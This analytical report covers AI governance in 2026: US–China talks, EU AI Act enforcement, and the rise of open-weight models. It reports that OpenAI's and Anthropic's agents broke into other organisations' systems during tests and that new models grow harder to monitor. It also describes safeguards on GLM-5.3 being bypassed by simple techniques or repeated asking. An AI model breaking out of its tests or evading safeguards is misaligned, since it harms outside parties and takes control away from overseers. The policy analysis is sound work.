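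Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Days earlier, the United States had announced new restrictions on technology exports to China, and China was threatening to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but the leaders announced no breakthrough.

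The next day Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government put the agreement into a written statement, and the public knows of it only from a television interview. The pledge is vaguer than the one about nuclear weapons, because a human approving a computer's list of targets would satisfy it. It still resembles the limit on autonomous weapons for which the Pentagon had punished Anthropic eight months before, although Anthropic had written its limit into a contract. The administration could defend both positions by saying that governments, not suppliers, should make such rules.

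Few analysts expect much more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the results of the September summit might already be near the limit of what the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

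Bessent had more modest hopes. Before Shenzhen, he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. That would at least bring their officials closer to asking developers for the same things. UDN reported that the governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

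## The European Union's rules for foreign AI developers

Nearly every frontier developer is based outside the European Union (EU), but the EU has a market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that puts an AI model on that market, wherever the company is based. A developer from outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there to deal with the authorities.

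### What the Act requires of developers

The most relevant duties concern general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the basic duties are that a developer must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training material.

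Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over the model. They have to test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips would take roughly a month to perform that many. The amount of computation is easy to estimate before anyone knows what a model can do, but it is a crude measure of danger, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computation. A developer may therefore argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, may designate a model below the threshold as posing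 such a risk. A developer that publishes a model's parameters under an open licence is excused from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves open what counts as adequate testing or an acceptable risk. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill in these details, after consulting developers, campaigners and academics. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code's three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

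Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the law either way. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and signatories also expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

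Under the safety chapter, signatories write a framework much like the ones companies promised at Seoul, with thresholds and safeguards. But they must also give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, along with a report on each model they release. The code gives developers two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It thus combines company commitments with oversight by a public authority that can act on what companies report.

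By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole AI code of practice, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The company supported that chapter but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed the whole code but warned of unintended consequences.

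Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. If the code did go far beyond the Act, that would be a good reason not to sign, since a company need only do what the law requires. But Meta still has to comply with the Act, and without the code it is less certain how to do so.

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have the same duties as Meta if they put their models on the European market. The news site Arab48 (2026) reported that the Commission's first requests for information went to both Chinese and Western companies.

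Only nine of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul, including xAI, have accepted the code's safety chapter. All nine are American, Canadian or French. The Chinese, South Korean and Emirati companies have not accepted it, perhaps because they sell less in Europe or have no model above the threshold. Europe's legal power seems to have made the promise more serious for companies with European customers, without making it attractive to the others.

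### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and order a developer to reduce the model's risks. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

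The Commission has used only the mildest of these powers. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material and had not joined its informal talks.

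The AI Office soon sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November the Office asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

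KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the companies' answers arrived on 24 November. Early in December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined any developer under these rules or taken a model off the market.

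The reporting duty has had some effect. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office. But she said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that developers don't always know what their agents are doing.

Virkkunen also described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that the Act's text does not require it. The code asks its signatories to use outside evaluators, with exceptions, so a developer that has not signed it could dispute this part of the Commission's request.

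The AI Office also has few people for this work; Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers complained that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. The Commission says it is preparing secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. It would need the developers' cooperation, and possibly the US government's, because the June order on Anthropic's models made no exception for foreign evaluators.

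### When a European rule spreads

Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named the Brussels Effect, gives several conditions for European rules to spread abroad in this way. Two are especially doubtful for AI: the European market must be too valuable for companies to leave, and a separate European version of the product must be too costly to offer.

Some parts of an AI product would be much easier than others to change only for Europe. Training a frontier model is so expensive that hardly anyone would train a separate one for Europe. If a European rule leads a developer to remove a dangerous ability during training, customers in Brazil get the safer model too. But a developer can easily refuse European accounts, release a product later in Europe, or show a privacy notice only to Europeans. Rules about how companies build a model are therefore likely to spread further than rules about who may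 use it or what users see.

Developers can also easily confine their reports to Europe. A developer that sends the AI Office a detailed account of a model's risks does not have to send it to any other government.

### Products that Europe got late, or not at all

Several companies have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, which gives some evidence on both conditions:

- On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later with an age check for Italians and a form with which Europeans could object to the use of their data for training. That same week it let users everywhere keep their conversations out of training, though an executive denied that the ban was the reason.
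- Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's regulator had asked for more information about privacy.
- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features, blaming an EU competition law, the Digital Markets Act. They reached European iPhones about five months after American ones.
- Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its next Llama models that could interpret images, because European regulation was too unpredictable. Its licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 then denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use such models directly.

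OpenAI, Google and Apple all returned to the European market within months, which suggests that it is hard to give up. Meta held out for longer, but it was giving Llama away, so it lost few direct sales. The size of the market probably matters much less to a developer that publishes its models for free.

These cases give less reason to think the second condition holds. All four companies treated Europe separately without much difficulty, and Meta did so with just a clause in a licence. The one change that clearly reached users everywhere, OpenAI's new setting, was cheap and popular. However, these disputes concerned privacy or competition, and companies would find it harder to confine the results of safety testing to one region.

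European rules can also spread if other governments copy them. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six American state bills, and found that all require developers to write a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, and publish at least part of what they do. These similarities may not come from copying Europe, since Anthropic had a safety framework before the AI Act was law, and the state bills that passed were mostly the ones that resembled what companies already did.

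American legislators have been more reluctant to copy the distinctive parts of the European rules. Their bills generally set higher computing thresholds and define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. New York and California considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea, while Illinois kept the requirement.

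### Pressure from Washington and from industry

Bertuzzi reported in August 2025 that the Trump administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Later that month Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December his trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target. A host state that penalises a foreign developer therefore has to consider how the developer's home state might retaliate against the host state's companies. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension.

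In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. They got part of what they wanted in a package of amendments known as the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the dates for general-purpose models' duties unchanged.

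The Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) also changed how the EU supervises the companies behind these models. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone now oversees an AI system if the same corporate group made both the system and the model inside it. OpenAI will therefore answer mostly to the AI Office for ChatGPT, rather than to 27 national regulators of varying strictness. The Office can inspect such companies' premises, make their commitments binding and impose repeated penalties until they comply.

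Another amendment removed the Commission's power under the original Act to give a code of practice general validity throughout the EU, which might have bound companies that refused to sign. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent technical staff, but leaves the funding to the EU's ordinary budget process.

The Commission still wants an agreement with the United States. According to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk, the Commission renewed its push for a global pact in November, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Virkkunen was pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

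### Models that a company never sells

The Act's duties apply once a developer puts its model on the European market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before then. Its preamble also exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents carried out their attacks during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the research exemption covers such tests.

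The Commission has a reasonable answer, because the Act tells developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. When enforcement began, the Commission said in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that the rules address AI acting outside human control. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although OpenAI could reply that it planned a closed test and never meant to involve Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest that officials could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

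That argument is strongest if the developer already sells the model in Europe, and much weaker if it never does. A company could keep its best model for the AI-driven research that worried Amodei and sell Europeans only a weaker one. The Commission might reply that a model that writes most of the code for a commercial product is essential to that product, but no court has ruled on this question.

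A company's home state can regulate it more easily, because it can do so whether or not the company sells anything. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the Commission does open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will have to say how far European law applies to work done in a San Francisco laboratory, and the companies could then challenge its answer in the EU's courts.

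## DeepSeek and the growing number of capable developers

The European Commission has put most of its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Promoting a norm by focusing on a few companies assumes that nobody else can build equally dangerous models. DeepSeek cast doubt on that assumption in January 2025, and by late 2026 several other companies were publishing models only months behind the leaders'.

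### R1 and the six-million-dollar figure

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek published the model's parameters under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and resell it. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips.

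Many news reports said R1 had cost less than $6 million to train. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it had turned into R1, and covered only V3's final training run. That run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure is believable for that run, because Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that V3's training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which implies that the chips ran at about a third of their rated speed.

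DeepSeek stated that its figure of about $6 million left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost only $294,000. A company starting from nothing would have to pay for researchers, failed experiments and access to about 2,000 chips before it could repeat the run. So R1 did not show that anyone with $6 million could become a frontier developer. But a company that wanted a similar model no longer had to train one from scratch, since it could download R1 and build on it.

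*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but the paper contrasts R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two models from the summer of 2026 that can do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China) developed GLM-5.3, and Moonshot developed Kimi K3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both scored 60 on an index of economically useful tasks in August, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek published V4-Pro in April. An article on traeai counts Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max among the most powerful open-weight releases. In September Xiaomi, better known for its phones, said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro had narrowly beaten GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on a later version of the index, SiliconANGLE reported. Mistral, the main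 European company that publishes its models, published Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

### How far behind the open models are

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading model, according to Epoch AI, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch measured the gap for each day as the time since the leading model was last not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day.

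The test was generous to the open models. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. Requiring a higher estimated score instead widened the gap to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

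Even six months may underestimate how far open-weight models lag behind the leading companies' models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so outsiders can't include those in the comparison.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need an expert. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, published in June, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which had 32 steps and would take a human expert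 about 20 hours. On that one, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and then stalled.

In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months, so the open models had caught up somewhat. They were also cheaper. A long network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The institute did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly better than they looked. But it tested only a few networks, which had no defenders. The open models also had not matched the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

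Estimates for a single model can differ by months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar to a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one at hacking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 about four months behind in hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Epoch AI put it 6 to 7 months behind.

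### How much time a safeguard buys

Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives one measure of how long a leading developer's restraint is effective. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). It gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's parameters on 28 August (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). If the two models are equally dangerous, Anthropic's restriction kept such a model from the public for 143 days.

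Anthropic's researchers think GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The Straits Times reported that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent. But Anthropic competes with Zhipu and gains if customers and officials think unrestricted models are dangerous. Epoch AI's estimate would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview was announced, so the 143 days are better treated as a minimum.

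The defenders in Project Glasswing used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Software companies also have to fix them and get the fixes to users, which can take longer. In October, researchers at Epoch AI gave the model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

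A pause by the leading companies has a different effect from a safeguard. Suppose a leading company would finish a dangerous model in January and an open-weight developer is four months behind.

- If the leader releases its model in January with good safeguards, the public gets an unprotected equivalent in May. Defenders have four months to prepare.
- If the leader finishes six weeks late, in mid-February, the unprotected model still appears in May. Defenders with access to the leader's model have only two and a half months.
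- If the leader finishes six months late, in July, the open-weight developer gets there first.

The leader does not delay the unprotected model in any of these cases. It can delay that model only if the open-weight developer depends on the leader's work, for example by training on its model's answers. The leader can still use a pause to improve its own safeguards, which was Anthropic's stated purpose in the autumn. However, a long pause by American companies alone would do little to slow the spread of a dangerous ability to developers that could reach it independently.

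The leaders would also lose customers. In the earlier invented example, two newcomers without the safeguard were enough to leave all five adopters worse off than if nobody had adopted it. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described such an opening for Zhipu in June, when the American government's order had made foreign customers doubt they could rely on American models.

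### Enforcement after publication

Anthropic obeyed that order by switching off Fable worldwide in a few hours. Zhipu could not do the same with GLM-5.3, because it has no control over copies others have downloaded. According to AISI, a developer that publishes a model's parameters permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards that turn out to be weak, or withdraw the model.

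Zhipu had built systems for GLM-5.3 to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to refuse malicious tasks, Baptista and Chen report for Reuters. The screening and monitoring work only where someone chooses to run them. The training stays with a downloaded copy, but the owner can often undo it easily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified or used the published model. The signatories of the 2026 Paris Call likewise only "acknowledged" that users might remove a model's safeguards.

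Attackers may not need to alter the model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given. When V4-Pro refused some of the British institute's tasks, the testers just asked again a few times.

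Publication also helps legitimate users, who can run a model without sending their data to anyone and without the risk that a company or government will take it away. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. A norm against publishing capable models would therefore have drawbacks, including for security.

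### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which found the commitments strongly similar to international efforts at the time. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories. The companies committed to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and support safety research. AGORA's summary includes no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop work on a model whose risks the company cannot contain.

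In July 2025 DeepSeek and other large signatories described how they were carrying out the commitments. That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, worked with the consultancy Concordia AI to publish a framework for managing frontier risks. The framework is more like the documents that companies promised in Seoul than the signatories' descriptions are, but it did not come from a leading commercial developer.

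Few Chinese developers have signed commitments abroad. Only Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai accepted the Seoul commitments, and none signed the Paris Call or the White House Accord.

Signing a commitment doesn't reliably predict a company's conduct, though. Zhipu had still not published the framework it promised at Seoul by the end of 2025, but in August 2026 it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks while it tested the model and let selected security partners use it. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, such a justification is a sign of a norm. The announcement was also good publicity for a model that Zhipu was presenting as a rival to Mythos, and two weeks is little time to fix software. Even so, Zhipu had adopted part of Anthropic's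 approach without having signed a commitment to do so.

### Reasons to think the group will stay small

Training costs keep rising, so some people doubt that so many companies will remain close to the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about three times as much computation to train V4-Pro as it had used for V3 sixteen months earlier. OpenAI may have used twenty times as much for GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for V3, although Epoch calls that estimate speculative. A company that wants to lead probably has to spend about as much as OpenAI.

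A developer that follows the leaders can use far less computation. DeepSeek's V3.2 came out four months after GPT-5 and scored only 3.5 points lower, with perhaps a sixteenth of the computation. Zhipu made GLM-5.3 without training a new base model, by training GLM-5.2 further on programming and security tasks in simulated environments. The model's score on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. A norm that covered only pretraining, the stage Anthropic postponed in November, would not have applied to this improvement.

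American export controls are a more deliberate barrier to entry. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, to comply with the original limits, but the United States banned its sale to China in 2023. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for him than money. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, said that China still lacked the most advanced chips and enough data to build a competitive frontier model.

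The controls probably explain some of the gap, and DeepSeek's failed attempts to train on Huawei's chips suggest that substitutes were not yet good enough. But the controls have not kept Chinese companies out. Smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's computing power for AI, by the estimate mentioned earlier, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that some large Chinese companies were training models in data centres in South-East Asia. The controls also do not distinguish between careful and careless developers, so a Chinese company that adopted every safeguard in the Seoul commitments would not get any more chips.

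The third argument is that the followers copy. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce them. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. DeepSeek's paper on R1 appeared in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but that its base model had been trained on any AI-written text already on the web. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models. Zhipu did not respond when asked about it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

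If the accusations are right, restraint by the leaders is more effective than the calendar above suggests, because a company can't copy a model it can't use. Kimi K3's results fit this idea. CAISI found that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder, whose headline suggested distillation as a possible reason for the gap. The American models on general sale refuse many requests to write attacks, so they would have given Moonshot few examples to copy. But a few weeks later GLM-5.3 scored well above Kimi K3 after practising on its own. Copying may have helped Zhipu get started, but it is unlikely to explain that gain.

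The leaders also pulled ahead again in 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the general gap at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so it had widened slightly by spring 2026. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, whereas GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a separate, slightly different assessment. If this continues, only a few companies will ever be at the frontier.

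That would help a norm about the newest and least understood models, such as Amodei's waiting period before a company uses such a model to build the next one. It would not help much with a norm about a particular danger, because the number of companies able to build a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview can keep growing while the number at the frontier stays the same.

### Adapting a norm to newcomers

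One response is to define the norm by what a model can do, regardless of who made it. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so a model can drop out of their scope when the leading models improve, even though it is no safer than before. The European threshold of 10²⁵ training operations stays fixed, but Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 is below it and GPT-4 is above it, even though Kimi K2.5 has the higher capability score (148 to 126). V4-Pro falls just short of the threshold, at 9.7 × 10²⁴. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it would have to notice the model first.

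A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid this. For instance, developers could agree to restrict any model that scores above a set level on a test like ExploitBench, and to retest models after every substantial round of training. They would need an outside tester, since a company might not try very hard to get a high score from its own model. CAISI and the British institute already test Chinese models, in some cases jointly. The threshold would also have to change over time. Once several models with a given ability are freely available, withholding another does little good, and a rule that still required it would mostly burden small developers.

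Another response is to place duties on suppliers of chips and computing power, who are fewer than developers. Cloud companies could identify customers who rent enough chips to train a capable model and ask them for evidence of safety testing. They could also monitor the open-weight models that customers run on rented machines. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick, so most people can't run it on a home computer and many will rent computing power instead.

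This control would be temporary. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Chinese developers can also use chips from Huawei and services from Chinese cloud companies, and these suppliers would take on such duties only if Beijing wanted them to. Supplier duties would probably work better against small newcomers and criminals than against the large Chinese companies that currently publish the strongest open models.

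Those companies would have to be persuaded, and their agreement would depend partly on the terms. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years and money to replace CFCs, and restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be free testing, help with safeguards and early warning of attacks that other developers had seen. A permanent ban on publishing capable models would be much harder for them to accept. Zhipu and Moonshot win foreign customers by publishing their models, while Anthropic publishes none and would lose nothing, so the ban would look like an attempt to raise rivals' costs.

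A waiting period before publication is a more promising condition. Zhipu has already accepted a two-week wait, and no one has reported that it was asked to. A shared norm could extend the wait to give software companies time to release fixes, and require the developer to give them the model in the meantime. The developer could still publish afterward. But the wait would have to apply to every open-weight developer at that level, since a developer that waited could otherwise lose users to one that didn't.

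Governments have so far done little to promote such terms. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of frontier models does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. However, Axios reported in August that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. Any new rule would affect only later models, because nobody can recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.
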